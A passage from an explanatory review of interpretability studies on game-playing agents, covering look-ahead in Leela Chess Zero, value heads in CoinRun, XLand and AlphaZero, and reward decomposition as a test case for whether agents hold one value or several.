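The common scale also covers only part of the agent's decision. The network plans for each box separately, and each layer has its own version of the plans. The order in which the agent pushes the boxes can determine whether it solves the level, but Taufeeque and colleagues can't explain how the network decides when to switch boxes. It sometimes alternates between two boxes in a way that saves walking, so it must take some account of both. A tiny change, such as starting the agent one square over, can also make it choose a different plan for no apparent reason.

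A commenter on *Pacing Outside the Box* doubted that the network would behave as a utility maximizer even if it plans, and on one training level it clearly doesn't. The agent pushes a box onto a target, removes it, pushes another box onto the same target, and repeats this indefinitely. Pushing a box onto the target adds 1 to the reward, removing it subtracts 1, and every step subtracts 0.1, so the agent loses reward on every cycle. An agent that compared whole outcomes on one accurate scale would stop. Such loops are rare, and a single scale with a bad estimate could also cause them, but a network that plans for each box separately might be expected to produce them.

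The network builds the separate plans for each box with the same kernels and for the same purpose, so they are more like several copies of one procedure and are not separate drives. No known mechanism adds up their results.

This also helps explain why the 2024 study found no value for each plan. It probed for the critic's output, which is one estimate of the return for the whole level. The path activations compare routes for one box and leave out the step cost, so they needn't resemble that estimate at any square. The timing of the data may also have mattered. The 2024 team trained its probes without the first five steps of every level because the plans were still forming then. On the level with two equally good paths, the network had chosen one by the end of the second step, so many similar choices may have been made before the data began.

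The two studies are therefore compatible. Neither found a total score for each complete plan. The network strengthens and weakens parts of several plans at once until only one route for each box is left.

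## Tracing look-ahead in a chess network

Several studies have traced how one strong chess network uses future moves, though nobody has analysed such a network as completely as the Sokoban network. In some positions, the chess network finds a winning move by looking ahead but then plays a different one. Of the behaviour described so far, this looks most like a conflict between two drives, but it could also happen because two methods of finding the best move give different results.

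### The network without its search

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program modelled on AlphaZero, so it normally combines a neural network with a tree search. The studies below mostly examine the network with the search switched off. The network then evaluates a position once and outputs a probability for every legal move. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) reports that even without search, the network reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

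The network is a transformer with 15 layers. It keeps a list of 768 numbers for each of the 64 squares, and 24 attention heads in each layer move information between squares. At the end, the policy head computes a single score for each move, using only the lists for the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands, called the target square. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

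Training pushes the policy's probabilities towards the share of visits that search gave each move in self-play games. The version in these studies learned from searches guided by an earlier network. The reward for winning therefore reaches the policy indirectly, through a search that favours moves with better predicted results.

### One line, two turns ahead

Jenner and colleagues wanted to know whether the network looks ahead or only recognizes patterns in the current position. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move and a listed best continuation. They count every turn by either player as a move, so the player who makes the first move also makes the third. They dropped puzzles that a weaker Leela network could solve, because pattern recognition might be enough for those. They also dropped puzzles that the main network got wrong, because it might not represent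 the correct continuation. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

This selection favours sacrifices. In 83 per cent of the remaining puzzles, compared with 47 per cent of the original ones, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture the piece that just moved there. The effects below were also stronger in these cases, so they describe hard tactical positions better than they describe chess in general.

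In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn takes it, and a white rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, its activations for h4 should affect its choice of the knight move. To test this, Jenner and colleagues made a small change to each board, such as adding or removing a piece. They chose changes that affected the main network's answer but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then patched activations from the altered position into the original one, one square and one layer at a time.

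Patching the third move's target square in layer 10 lowered the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Patching the most damaging of 61 other squares in each puzzle lowered the log-odds by only 0.55 on average. The square the researchers had altered mattered most in earlier layers, and the first move's target square mattered most in later ones. In the example, information about the altered square seems to reach h4 and then g6.

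One attention head in layer 12 carries part of this information. A head computes 4,096 weights, one for each pair of squares, which set how much one square receives from the other. One of these weights brings information from the third move's target square to the first move's target square. When the researchers set that weight to zero, the log-odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5 in over 10 per cent of puzzles. Setting the other 4,095 weights to zero had a much smaller effect.

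Other heads have patterns that match the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. The researchers blocked the relevant piece's heads from carrying information out of the third move's target square, which should hide what the piece could do from there. The log-odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of the puzzles with longer continuations, so the network seems to use the consequences of the third move as well as the move itself.

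A probe trained on the activations predicted the third move with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights. The puzzles were filtered to those that have one best line and that the network solves, which helps explain the high accuracy. Still, the probe and patching results together are good evidence that the network represents a future move and uses it.

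### Further ahead, and a second line

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) applied the same methods to longer puzzles. Patching the fifth move's target square affected the first move in most types of puzzle. Patching the seventh move's target square had a small effect, and probes could read that move only slightly better than in a random network, so it is probably close to the limit of the network's look-ahead.

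The effect depends heavily on where the pieces land. It is strongest when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved and the player next moves to a different square. It is weakest when the player next moves to the square the opponent has just moved to. The head in layer 12 follows roughly the same rule whether the pattern occurs at moves one to three or three to five. That head matters more in lines that end in checkmate, while another head in the same layer matters more in lines that don't. Cruz could not determine whether this is planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

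To look for alternative lines, Cruz selected about 600 puzzles in which the network gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30 per cent. These moves begin lines A and B. Patching the target square of B's third move often raised the odds of A's first move, and patching the target square of A's third move often raised the odds of B's first move. Cruz concludes that the network considers several lines. The samples were small, with 36 to 111 puzzles in each reported group.

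This experiment shows that the network can represent two lines at once, and that a later move in a line supports the first move of that line. It doesn't show that the network compares the lines before its final step, because the softmax alone would produce the effect that Cruz measured. Suppose A and B have equal scores, so each has a probability of 50 per cent. If the patch lowers B's score by 1, A's probability rises to 73 per cent although A's score hasn't changed.

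The lines may have little contact before that point. Cruz found that the head in layer 12 seemed to carry information within each line but not between them. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, found something similar in BT4, a newer Leela network. They trained sparse substitutes for its layers, which split each layer's work into many small features. For each of the network's top two moves, they then selected the 100 features that most influenced it. On average, about 13 features appeared on both lists, or 7.05 per cent of the combined list. When the network clearly favoured one move, the overlap fell to 1.63 per cent.

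In those clear cases, removing one feature changed later features for the same move by 67.1 per cent on average, but those for the other move by only 1.8 per cent. The network seems to score its leading moves largely in parallel. It could still use the few shared features to compare moves, but Lin and colleagues did not test for this.

### Reading a move from every layer

The policy head turns the last layer's activations into a move, and the logit lens uses it to do the same with the activations of earlier layers. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, adapted this method to the network that Jenner and colleagues had studied. To read a layer, they zeroed out everything that later layers would add, kept the steps that rescale the activations, and passed the result to the policy head. They then had the resulting players compete against each other.

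| Where they read the move | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Input, before any layer | 351 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 10 | 1,082 |
| Layer 12 | 1,356 |
| Layer 13 (last but one) | 1,670 |
| Full network | 2,268 |

Play improves with depth, but the network's ranking of moves has almost no correlation with its final ranking until the last few layers, so it doesn't settle on one answer gradually. In one puzzle, the network favours queen moves at the input, captures in the early layers, and a queen check that loses the queen in layers 9 and 10. Layer 12 gives a rook move a probability of 52 per cent. The winning knight sacrifice gets 49 per cent in layer 13 and 88 per cent in the final output.

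The logit lens shows what the policy head would output if the later layers contributed nothing, a condition the network was never trained for. The earlier layers do not themselves select a move.

### Solutions that disappear

In some puzzles, the correct move ranks first in an earlier layer but is no longer first in the final output. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. The full network solved 88.6 per cent of a general set of 10,000 puzzles. Their figures imply that about 450 of the rest, or roughly two fifths of its failures, were forgotten puzzles. Forgotten puzzles also occur in several other Leela networks.

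In one forgotten puzzle, Black can force checkmate in two by sacrificing the queen. The sacrifice has a probability of 57.0 per cent in layer 13 but falls to 36.0 per cent in the final output, just behind a pawn move that loses the game, at 36.1 per cent.

To study such cases, the researchers applied Jenner and colleagues' filters to the Lichess puzzles and collected 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 that the network solved. They also required that, after the correct first move, the network give each of the player's later moves a probability above 50 per cent. In 87.3 per cent of the forgotten puzzles the solution involves a sacrifice, and in 68.3 per cent the network instead chooses a quiet move, one that neither captures nor gives check.

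The network may have ranked some of these solutions first only because its early layers favour captures, which make up 77.9 per cent of the correct moves in the forgotten puzzles. But in 63.4 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, the correct move still ranks first after the final layer's attention step and loses that place only in the last processing step. An early preference for captures doesn't easily explain why the correct move stays first that late.

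The network clearly still looks ahead on the forgotten puzzles. When the researchers repeated the look-ahead experiments on them, patching produced the same pattern across squares and layers, with somewhat smaller effects. The probe decoded the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent for solved puzzles.

It is harder to show that look-ahead put the correct move on top. Sandmann and colleagues took 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which patching had detected look-ahead and the correct move ranked first in layer 13. Removing the key weight in layer 12 took the correct move off the top in 29.9 per cent of them, compared with 9.8 per cent when they removed all the head's other weights. Removing a matching weight in layer 13 as well raised the figure to 44.4 per cent. These are lower bounds, because the information can take other routes. Still, fewer than half of these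 cases directly support the claim that the network solves a puzzle by looking ahead and then discards the answer.

### The case for a safety prior

Sandmann and colleagues attribute the change to learned priors, meaning tendencies to favour kinds of moves that usually turn out well. Most sacrifices lose material for nothing, so a tendency to avoid them would help in ordinary games but hurt in puzzles where the sacrifice wins.

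To look for such priors, they used Stockfish 8, an older chess program whose evaluation formula scores features such as king safety and threats separately. They calculated how much each legal move would change one of these scores, then averaged the changes, weighting each by the probability a layer gave the move. Suppose a sacrifice lowers king safety by 50 points and a quiet move raises it by 20. The average is −29 if a layer gives the sacrifice 70 per cent and the quiet move 30 per cent, and −1 if the percentages are reversed. Over 10,000 positions from computer games, the late layers shifted towards moves that protect the player's king and reduce the opponent's threats.

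That is only a correlation, so they also edited the network. They found the direction in its activations that most increases its preference for reducing the opponent's threats, then pushed the layer 13 activations the opposite way by half their average size. The network's success rate on the general puzzles rose from 88.6 to about 92.4 per cent. It solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed and failed 129 it had previously solved. The same edit recovered 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles in the larger set, which the researchers had not used to choose the edit. Edits along random directions did much worse.

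The edit may partly work by making the network more aggressive in general. In 98.3 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, the solution starts with a capture, a check or a sacrifice, so almost anything that promotes such moves should help. The edit also solved 34.4 per cent of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, and those gains can't come from recovering a solution that an earlier layer had ranked first.

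Sandmann and colleagues tested this alternative. Stockfish features that better distinguish captures, checks, sacrifices and quiet moves also tended to work better for steering, with a moderate correlation of 0.45. All four safety features worked better than this relationship predicts, though the safety of the player's own king did so only slightly. In another test, they pushed the network towards aggression as early as layer 2. About three quarters of the resulting gain for recovered puzzles appeared only in the final layer, which suggests that the edit mainly weakened that layer's switch to a different move. A preference for safe moves is therefore a well-supported cause, but nobody has yet found the weights that implement it.

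In a separate example, Lin and colleagues examined a position where White can checkmate at once with the queen, but BT4 gives that move a probability of only 28.8 per cent and a safer pawn capture 35.8 per cent. When they removed a feature that detects a white pawn near the king, the probability of the checkmating move rose to 90.6 per cent. They traced the mistake to too much weight on defence. This is a single position, but the error is in the same direction.

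### Competing mechanisms or competing aims

The results on the forgotten puzzles could reflect a contest between a drive to win and a drive to stay safe, or two mechanisms that both serve the single aim of winning. In the second case, look-ahead might add 3 to a sacrifice's score because the line ends in checkmate, while the prior subtracts 4 because sacrifices usually fail. Both would be estimates of how much the sacrifice helps to win, though the prior's estimate is worse in this position.

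The training process supports this second explanation. Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that generates Leela's training targets on the forgotten puzzles, and on average 93.1 per cent of its visits went to the correct move. If these positions had come up in training, the network would have learned to play the sacrifice. Its training rewards a safe king only to the extent that it helps win games. A network can acquire aims that its training never specified, as the CoinRun agents did, so this evidence makes a separate aim less likely but doesn't rule one out.

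The final layer also helps more often than it hurts. If its moves were read from layer 13 instead, the network would solve 43.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles but only 76.7 per cent of those it normally solves. Across these two sets, that would correct about 3,800 answers and spoil about 5,500. The final layer adds about 600 Elo points in ordinary play. We would expect these results if the final layer applied a rule of thumb that is usually right.

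A gap between what a network represents and what it does is, by itself, weak evidence about its aims. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) studied Maia-2, a chess transformer trained to predict the moves of human players at a given rating, in positions where it blunders at low ratings and finds the best move at high ones. Probes for 172 chess concepts, such as threats to particular pieces, were about 96 per cent accurate at every rating. Retraining only the last layer to pick the best move raised accuracy at the lowest ratings from 14.4 to 82.8 per cent.

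Maia-2 therefore represents threats that it doesn't act on, much like Leela in the forgotten puzzles. This is correct behaviour for Maia-2, because its task is to copy weak players, mistakes included, but it is an error by the standard of Leela's training.

As in the maze network, the shared scale in the last layer doesn't help decide between the two explanations. The contributions of look-ahead and the prior might add up before that point, as in the example with 3 and −4, or a gate might suppress sacrifices under certain conditions. The researchers can't tell which without a detailed account of the final layer.

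### Representing a line and evaluating it

The look-ahead experiments show that the network represents future moves, but not whether it represents how good they are. A network could store "rook to h4" on the relevant square and pass that information back to the knight move without estimating the line's value. Patching can't separate the two, because copying a square's activations replaces everything stored there, including any estimate of the move's value. Jenner and colleagues point out that they followed one line in each puzzle and did not test whether the network compares several.

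The closest evidence comes from Leela's value head. When Sandmann and colleagues gave the network the position after each move, the value head rated the correct move above the network's own choice in 97.0 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. But each of those positions was a new input, evaluated in a separate run of the network. In the original position, the value head gave the player only a 21.6 per cent chance of winning on average, so the network had not evaluated the position as won when it chose the wrong move. This low estimate is still weak evidence about the line itself, because the value head predicts the result of the network's own play, which usually misses the sacrifice. Some features in BT4's last layer also track whether a position is very good or very bad, but they describe the whole board rather than one line.

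The missing experiment would change the value of a line while keeping its moves the same. Researchers could take positions with two lines, as Cruz did, and vary the piece that line A wins at the end, making it a rook in one version and a knight in another. A chess engine could check that the best moves hadn't changed. The researchers would then look for a signal that rises with the value of the captured piece while the output of a probe for A's third move stays the same. The signal should also respond when a line ends in a winning checkmate, because otherwise it may only be detecting rooks.

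If researchers found a signal for the worth of line A, they could increase it and record the scores of the first moves of lines A and B before the softmax. Increasing it should raise the score of A's first move by a similar amount in different positions. If the score of B's first move also fell, the network would be comparing the lines before its final step.

The same signal would help explain the forgotten puzzles. If it were high for the winning sacrifice and the network still made a quiet move, the network would be choosing a move against its own evaluation, which would make a separate preference for safety more plausible. A low signal would mean that the network had represented the right moves without representing that they win.

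## Reading the value head and comparing it with behaviour

It is unclear whether the chess network represents how good a line is, but most of the agents described so far contain at least one estimate of how well things are going, which is the output of the value head. Having a value head is not in itself evidence that the policy compares options on one scale, but researchers can learn more by checking whether the value head's estimates match what the agent does.

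### The end wall in CoinRun

Langosco and colleagues made this comparison on the CoinRun agent that runs past the coin. They recorded the critic's output for 950 images from different stages of the game's levels, some with a coin in view and some without. The output was much higher at the end of a level than anywhere else, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

In maps of how sensitive the critic's output was to each pixel, the end wall stood out at least as much as the coin. These maps are only a rough guide to what the critic was responding to, because the direction of an effect often made no sense. Buzzsaws, for example, sometimes seemed to raise the value. The comparison of images with and without coins is better evidence that the critic ignores the coin.

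On ordinary levels, going right and going to the wall look the same. The researchers distinguished the two by letting the agent pass through the end wall. An agent that sought the states its critic scored highest would stop at the wall or come back to it. The agent reached the wall 114 times and walked through it every time. In a typical episode, the critic's estimate peaked at about step 35, when the agent was just left of the wall, but the agent kept going right.

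The agent was rewarded for getting the coin, but the critic's value estimates followed the wall and the actor moved right. Langosco and colleagues describe the actor's goal as a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy".

### How one reward can produce two proxies

Langosco and colleagues attribute the mismatch to different inductive biases, meaning that the solutions easiest for the actor to learn differ from those easiest for the critic. They don't say what these biases are, but the actor chooses actions while the critic estimates future reward, and that difference may be enough to explain the result.

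Discounting makes a distant coin worth less than a near one, so the critic has to output different values at different points in a level. To do this, it needs a visual cue for how near the end is, and the tall wall at the end of every level is a good one. The actor only has to choose the correct button, which on the training levels usually means going right and jumping over obstacles, whether or not the wall is in view.

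The critic influences the actor during training. When a step to the right brings the wall into view, the critic's estimate rises, and PPO makes that step more likely. But this changes action probabilities only on the screens the agent visits. "Go right" and "go to the wall" produce the same actions on those screens and differ only beyond the wall, where the agent never went in training.

On the training levels, an agent would behave the same way whether its goal was the coin, the wall or the right-hand side. To tell these goals apart, a researcher would need the value head to be informative in unfamiliar conditions. A permeable wall may be so unfamiliar that the critic's estimates beyond it mean little. If so, the value head is a poor guide to the agent's goal there.

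Langosco and colleagues point out that a mismatch between actor and critic could cause goal misgeneralization even if the critic had learned the true value function. A researcher might find that the critic's output rose only for coins, conclude that the agent was pursuing coins, and then see the agent run past one.

The mismatch is also poor evidence for two drives. The critic's output has no effect on the agent's actions after training, so the value it assigns to the wall isn't a drive competing with another one.

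### Splitting a value estimate among objects

Two years earlier, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined another CoinRun agent in *Understanding RL Vision*. They trained it with PPO for about 2 billion steps on the original version of the game, and it failed on about 1 level in 200. Because the coin is the only reward, they treated the value estimate as the discounted probability of finishing the level and reported it as a percentage.

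They wanted to know how much each visible object contributed to the estimate. To do this they used integrated gradients, a method that divides a network's output among its activations. Let a be the activations in one layer and F(a) the value that the later layers compute from them. The method scales all the activations up from zero to their actual levels and measures the sensitivity of F to each one along the way. The contribution of activation i is

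aᵢ × (average of ∂F/∂aᵢ between 0 and a),

and the contributions add up to F(a) − F(0).

Averaging matters because the sensitivity at the end point can be misleading. Suppose F rises from 0 to 1 as a single activation increases, then stays at 1, and the activation is 2. A small change there has no effect on F, so the sensitivity is zero. The average sensitivity from 0 to 2 is 0.5, and multiplying it by the activation gives a contribution of 1, the full amount by which the activation raised F.

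Hilton and colleagues applied this method to the third of the network's five convolutional layers, then grouped the contributions into a few detectors for objects such as coins, buzzsaws and enemies. Coins usually raised the value estimate, while buzzsaws and enemies usually lowered it.

The method also explained some odd changes in the value estimate. The estimate once rose from 95 to 98 per cent for a single step because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background set off the coin detector. Another time it fell from 94 to 85 per cent, mainly because the network mistook the crouching agent for a buzzsaw. These errors were too brief to affect the agent's behaviour, so they can't show whether a lasting change in value would have affected it.

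The coin raised the value estimate in this network but had no effect on it in the one Langosco and colleagues tested. The two teams used different networks and slightly different versions of the game, and chance could also play a part. Hilton and colleagues note that coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level, so the network can divide the credit between them in many ways. The first two rows of the table show their example, in which the estimate should rise by 2 percentage points when the end comes into view. The third row is closer to the network in which the coin had no effect.

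| Credit for the coin | Credit for the wall | Coin and wall together | Wall alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +2 | +1 |
| +3 | −1 | +2 | −1 |
| 0 | +2 | +2 | +2 |

All three are equally accurate on the training levels. A negative contribution from the wall in the second row would only correct for giving the coin too much credit, so it wouldn't mean that the agent avoids walls.

A value head can be accurate for reasons unrelated to the agent's target. Hilton and colleagues trained another agent on a fixed set of 100 levels. In one run it finished 99.96 per cent of those levels but only 62 per cent of new ones. Its value estimate rose smoothly through each level and depended on irrelevant background objects, which suggests the network had memorized how many steps were left.

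### Making the agent blind to buzzsaws

Hilton and colleagues tested their object detectors by editing the network. If v is the direction in the activations that corresponds to buzzsaws, they changed the next layer's weights so that it received

h′ = h − v × (v·h) / ‖v‖²

in place of the activations h. This removes the part of h that lies along v and leaves the rest alone. They then ran each version of the network on 10,000 levels and recorded what caused the failures.

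| Network | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several causes or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Blind to buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Blind to enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |

The edits were well targeted. Collisions with enemies moving right probably increased as a side effect of the second edit, since enemies can change direction. However, the edits only partly blinded the network. When the researchers made the buzzsaws invisible and left the network unedited, buzzsaws caused it to fail on 32.20 per cent of levels, so the network must have other ways of detecting them.

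The buzzsaw detector lowers the value estimate, and without it the agent runs into buzzsaws. The edited layer feeds both the value head and the policy head, so the edit shows only that the policy needs the detector. It doesn't establish that the agent avoids buzzsaws because it evaluates them as bad, since the policy could use the detector to trigger a jump without evaluating anything.

The network's final layer has ten outputs, one for the value and nine for the actions, and computes all of them from the same 512 numbers. Removing the buzzsaw's effect on the value output alone would not have changed the agent's play. The policy might still use an evaluation contained in those 512 numbers, but researchers would have to change that evaluation without changing what the network detects to show this.

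### The value of "A or B"

Researchers can also check whether an agent's value estimates are consistent with one another. Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, did this with agents that DeepMind trained in XLand, a simulated 3D world with a vast number of games. Each agent receives a description of its goal, which may contain alternatives, such as "hold the purple sphere or hold the yellow sphere". The agent earns a reward of 1 for every step on which the goal is satisfied, and an episode lasts 900 steps.

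For a player that acts optimally, a goal with two alternatives is worth at least as much as the better one alone:

V*(A or B) ≥ max(V*(A), V*(B)).

The player can always ignore B and do whatever it would have done for A, and it will earn at least as much reward.

Suppose the agent can reach the purple sphere after 100 steps and hold it until an opponent takes it at step 500. The yellow sphere is available only for the last 300 steps. Ignoring discounting, "purple" is worth 400 and "yellow" is worth 300. "Purple or yellow" is worth 700, because the agent can hold one and then the other. Averaging the two would give 350 for the combined goal, which would fail the test because it is below the 400 for "purple" alone. An estimate of 400 would pass even though it is much too low, and an estimate of 900 would pass even though it is too high.

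The agent's estimates passed about 90 per cent of the time on goals with more than one alternative, but Stooke and colleagues had designed the agent to have a coherent scale of value. Its network computes a value for the whole goal and for each alternative. An extra term in the training objective pushes the value of the whole goal towards that of the best alternative whenever it is lower. The 90 per cent figure therefore mainly measures how well this training worked. It doesn't show that an ordinary agent would develop such consistency by itself.

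The failures are also hard to interpret. The inequality applies to optimal play, while the agent's estimates are meant to predict its own play. If the agent wasted time hesitating between two spheres, it could earn less with two alternatives than with one. A lower estimate for the combined goal would then be correct, even though it fails the test.

The network prepares a separate internal state for each alternative. If it estimates that an alternative has a higher value than the whole goal, it switches to the state for that alternative and uses it to choose actions. These value estimates therefore affect what the agent does after training, unlike the critic's estimates in CoinRun.

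In one episode, the agent could earn reward by putting a black pyramid on an orange floor or next to a yellow sphere, among other options. At first it couldn't see the sphere, and the value of the whole goal was closest to the value of the floor option. About 2.5 seconds in, the sphere came into view, the value of the sphere option rose sharply, and the agent took the pyramid to the sphere. We would expect this pattern if the agent compares the values of its options, but this is a single selected episode. A stronger test would be to raise the value of one option artificially and see whether the agent switches to it.

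The researchers could also decode from the agent's activations whether it was in a rewarding state and whether it correctly recognized the conditions that made that state rewarding. They could not decode the status of every condition in the goal, including conditions for alternatives the agent might not be pursuing. The agent may therefore evaluate those alternatives without keeping a detailed record of each one.

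### What goes into AlphaZero's value

In AlphaZero, the search uses the value head to choose moves, so its estimates matter during play. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* investigates what they depend on by predicting them from concepts that chess players use. The formula is

predicted value = tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + b),

where each c is the score for a concept, each w is its weight, and tanh keeps the result between −1 and +1.

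The first version used only the difference between the two players' numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. After 128,000 of the million training steps, the weights had settled close to the piece values that chess players normally use. For example, if a pawn had a weight of 0.1 and a knight 0.3, a player who was a knight ahead and a pawn behind would get tanh(0.3 − 0.1), or about 0.20.

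The second version used broader scores from Stockfish 8. Material (the pieces each side has) began to predict AlphaZero's value after about 16,000 training steps, and king safety, threats and mobility began to contribute at about 32,000. Space (control of territory) contributed less and started later.

King safety and material both contribute to one total here, as object type and distance did for the agent that adds them. Finding king safety in the value estimate is therefore not evidence of a separate drive to keep the king safe.

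The formula describes the value head's output, but the network may calculate that output differently. Probes for threats and for the difference in piece counts worked best in fairly early layers and much worse in later ones, so these quantities may be intermediate steps that the network later combines in more complicated ways. Many chess concepts also overlap, so it is hard to tell which ones the network uses. Even a perfect fit would not show that AlphaZero developed a unified value by itself, because its designers required the value head to produce one number.

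The policy head also calls for caution. The researchers compared four training runs on a standard opening, the Ruy Lopez, in which Black has two main replies. Two runs gave the pawn move a6 a probability of 89.2 and 85.8 per cent, and the knight move f6 5.5 and 7.7 per cent. The other two gave the knight move 92.8 and 88.9 per cent, and the pawn move 2.0 and 4.6 per cent. Yet in chess theory there is no major difference between the two replies. The policy head is trained to match how often the search visits each move, and those visits concentrate on a few moves, so a strong preference can develop between moves of nearly equal worth. The log-odds of a policy's choices are therefore a poor measure of how much more the agent values one option than another.

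### When the policy and the value disagree

AlphaZero's training objective doesn't require the policy and value heads to agree. One term penalizes the difference between the value estimate and the game's result, and another penalizes the difference between the policy and the search's choices. Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, studied the consequences in small games where they could calculate the correct result of a position.

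In tic-tac-toe, AlphaZero learned to play perfectly but gave many positions the wrong value. In some, the policy chose a winning move while the value head predicted a loss. The errors were largest in positions that rarely or never came up in training.

For larger games, the researchers searched for bad estimates by making AlphaZero play its lowest-rated move at every turn. They kept the endgame positions with large value errors, which gave them 10,241 positions in 4 × 4 tic-tac-toe and 52,768 in Connect Four. The average squared error was 2.63 in tic-tac-toe and 2.36 in Connect Four. A squared error of 2.63 is roughly what the value head would get by predicting −0.62 in a won position. Because the researchers kept only positions with large errors, these averages don't show how often the value head is wrong in normal play.

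To measure disagreement, Grupen and colleagues used a softmax to convert the values of the positions one move ahead into a second policy. They calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence between AlphaZero's usual policy and this one. The divergence is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. It averaged 1.41 on the selected positions in 4 × 4 tic-tac-toe and 0.975 on those in Connect Four.

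Part of this divergence would remain even if the two heads agreed on the best move. Suppose a position has ten legal moves, one that wins (+1) and nine that lose (−1), and the value head rates them all correctly. The softmax gives the winning move a probability of only 45 per cent, because values between −1 and +1 are too close together to produce a confident choice. If the usual policy always plays the winning move, the divergence is 0.80. This may help explain why, in ordinary tic-tac-toe, a version of AlphaZero that had trained from random positions had a high divergence even though it made no large value errors. The positions where the policy picks a win and the value head predicts a loss are clearer evidence of disagreement.

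The researchers reduced the divergence by sometimes choosing moves from the value-based policy during training. They also added rotated, reflected and colour-reversed copies of positions where the value head was inconsistent. In 4 × 4 tic-tac-toe, the divergence on the selected positions fell from 1.41 to 0.33 and the value error from 2.63 to 1.20. AlphaZero still learned to play well about as quickly as before. The policy and value heads can therefore agree much better than they do after standard training.

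This disagreement need not harm AlphaZero's play, because the search combines the two heads. In each simulation, it chooses the move with the highest

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n),

where Q is the average value found after the move, P is the policy's probability for it, n is the number of visits to the move, N is the total number of visits to all moves, and c is a constant. Suppose c is 2. The policy gives move A 90 per cent and move B 10 per cent, but A always leads to a value of −0.2 and B to +0.4. After 25 simulations, A has 13 visits and B has 12. After 2,500, A has only about 150. The policy matters most at first, but the values decide the choice if the search runs for long enough.

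When AlphaZero searches, it compares moves on a common scale because its programmers wrote the formula for doing so. This doesn't show how the policy head chooses on its own. Sandmann and colleagues found a similar disagreement in Leela's forgotten puzzles, where the value head usually rated the correct move above the one the policy chose.

*Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022), a study of the board game Hex, shows how search can correct a policy during training. In Hex, two players take turns filling cells, and each tries to build a chain between two opposite edges of the board. One useful pattern is the bridge, in which two pieces have two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one cell, the player fills the other and the pieces connect. The researchers tested whether an AlphaZero agent could use such patterns at 21 points in its training.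 They built positions in which the agent would win if it responded correctly and lose if it didn't.

The agent with search began to pass these tests earlier in training than the policy head did alone. So for a time the search overrode the policy's choices, until the policy learned to make the same moves. This disagreement between policy and search is related to, but different from, one between policy and value, because the search could have found the right move through the value head or because its simulations reached the end of the game.

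Lovering and colleagues also trained probes for nine patterns. The probes worked best in the last layers for patterns that could win the game at once, and in the middle layers for patterns that were useful only in the longer term. They did not test whether failing to represent a pattern caused the agent to misplay it.

### Win, draw and loss

AlphaZero's value head predicts an expected score, in which a draw counts as half a win. Leela's predicts the chances of a win, a draw and a loss separately, which might seem to conflict with the idea of a single value. According to Lc0 (2023), the project that develops Leela, the program gained this three-output head in February 2019. Lc0's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* (2020) reports that all the project's networks since July 2019 have had one.

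The three outputs contain information that a single score leaves out. In an example from Lc0, Leela predicts a 39.5 per cent chance of a win, a 32.4 per cent chance of a draw and a 28.1 per cent chance of a loss, which gives an expected score of 0.395 + 0.324/2, or 0.557. A position with an 11.4 per cent chance of a win, an 88.6 per cent chance of a draw and no chance of a loss has the same expected score but is far less risky.

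Lc0 describes two drawn games from a computer chess championship. In one, Stockfish rated the position as exactly equal from move 22, but Leela put the probability of a draw below 50 per cent until move 50. In the other, Leela put it high from early on.

To rank moves, the search must combine the win, draw and loss probabilities into one score. A draw usually counts as half a win, so the position in Lc0's example scores 0.557, slightly more than the 0.55 for a position with a 50 per cent chance of a win, 10 per cent of a draw and 40 per cent of a loss. If a draw were worth only 0.3, the first position would score 0.492 and the second 0.53, so the search would rank the riskier position higher even though the network's predictions were the same.

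The three outputs of Leela's value head predict whether the game will end in a win, a draw or a loss. Predicting these results separately does not mean that Leela has separate drives to win, draw or avoid losing. The engineers choose how much a draw is worth compared with a win when they combine the outputs for the search.

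## Agents built with separate values as a comparison

Agents that engineers build with separate values could give researchers a known answer to check their methods against. Researchers had no such answer when they reported several goals in the maze network, or no overall score for a plan in the Sokoban network. The designers of an agent with separate values know how many values it has and how it combines them, so a researcher can see what such a design looks like from inside and whether probes, patching and ablation would detect it.

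### Splitting the reward

The usual way to build such an agent is reward decomposition. An engineer writes the reward as a sum of parts and trains a separate Q function on each part, so that Q₁ estimates only future reward of the first kind, Q₂ only future reward of the second kind, and so on. The agent adds up these values for each action and takes the action with the highest total:

Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Qₙ(s, a).

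Suppose a delivery robot earns points for parcels and loses points if its battery runs flat. When the battery is low, its Q values might be:

| Action | Parcels | Battery | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on delivering | 8 | −6 | 2 |
| Recharge | 5 | −1 | 4 |

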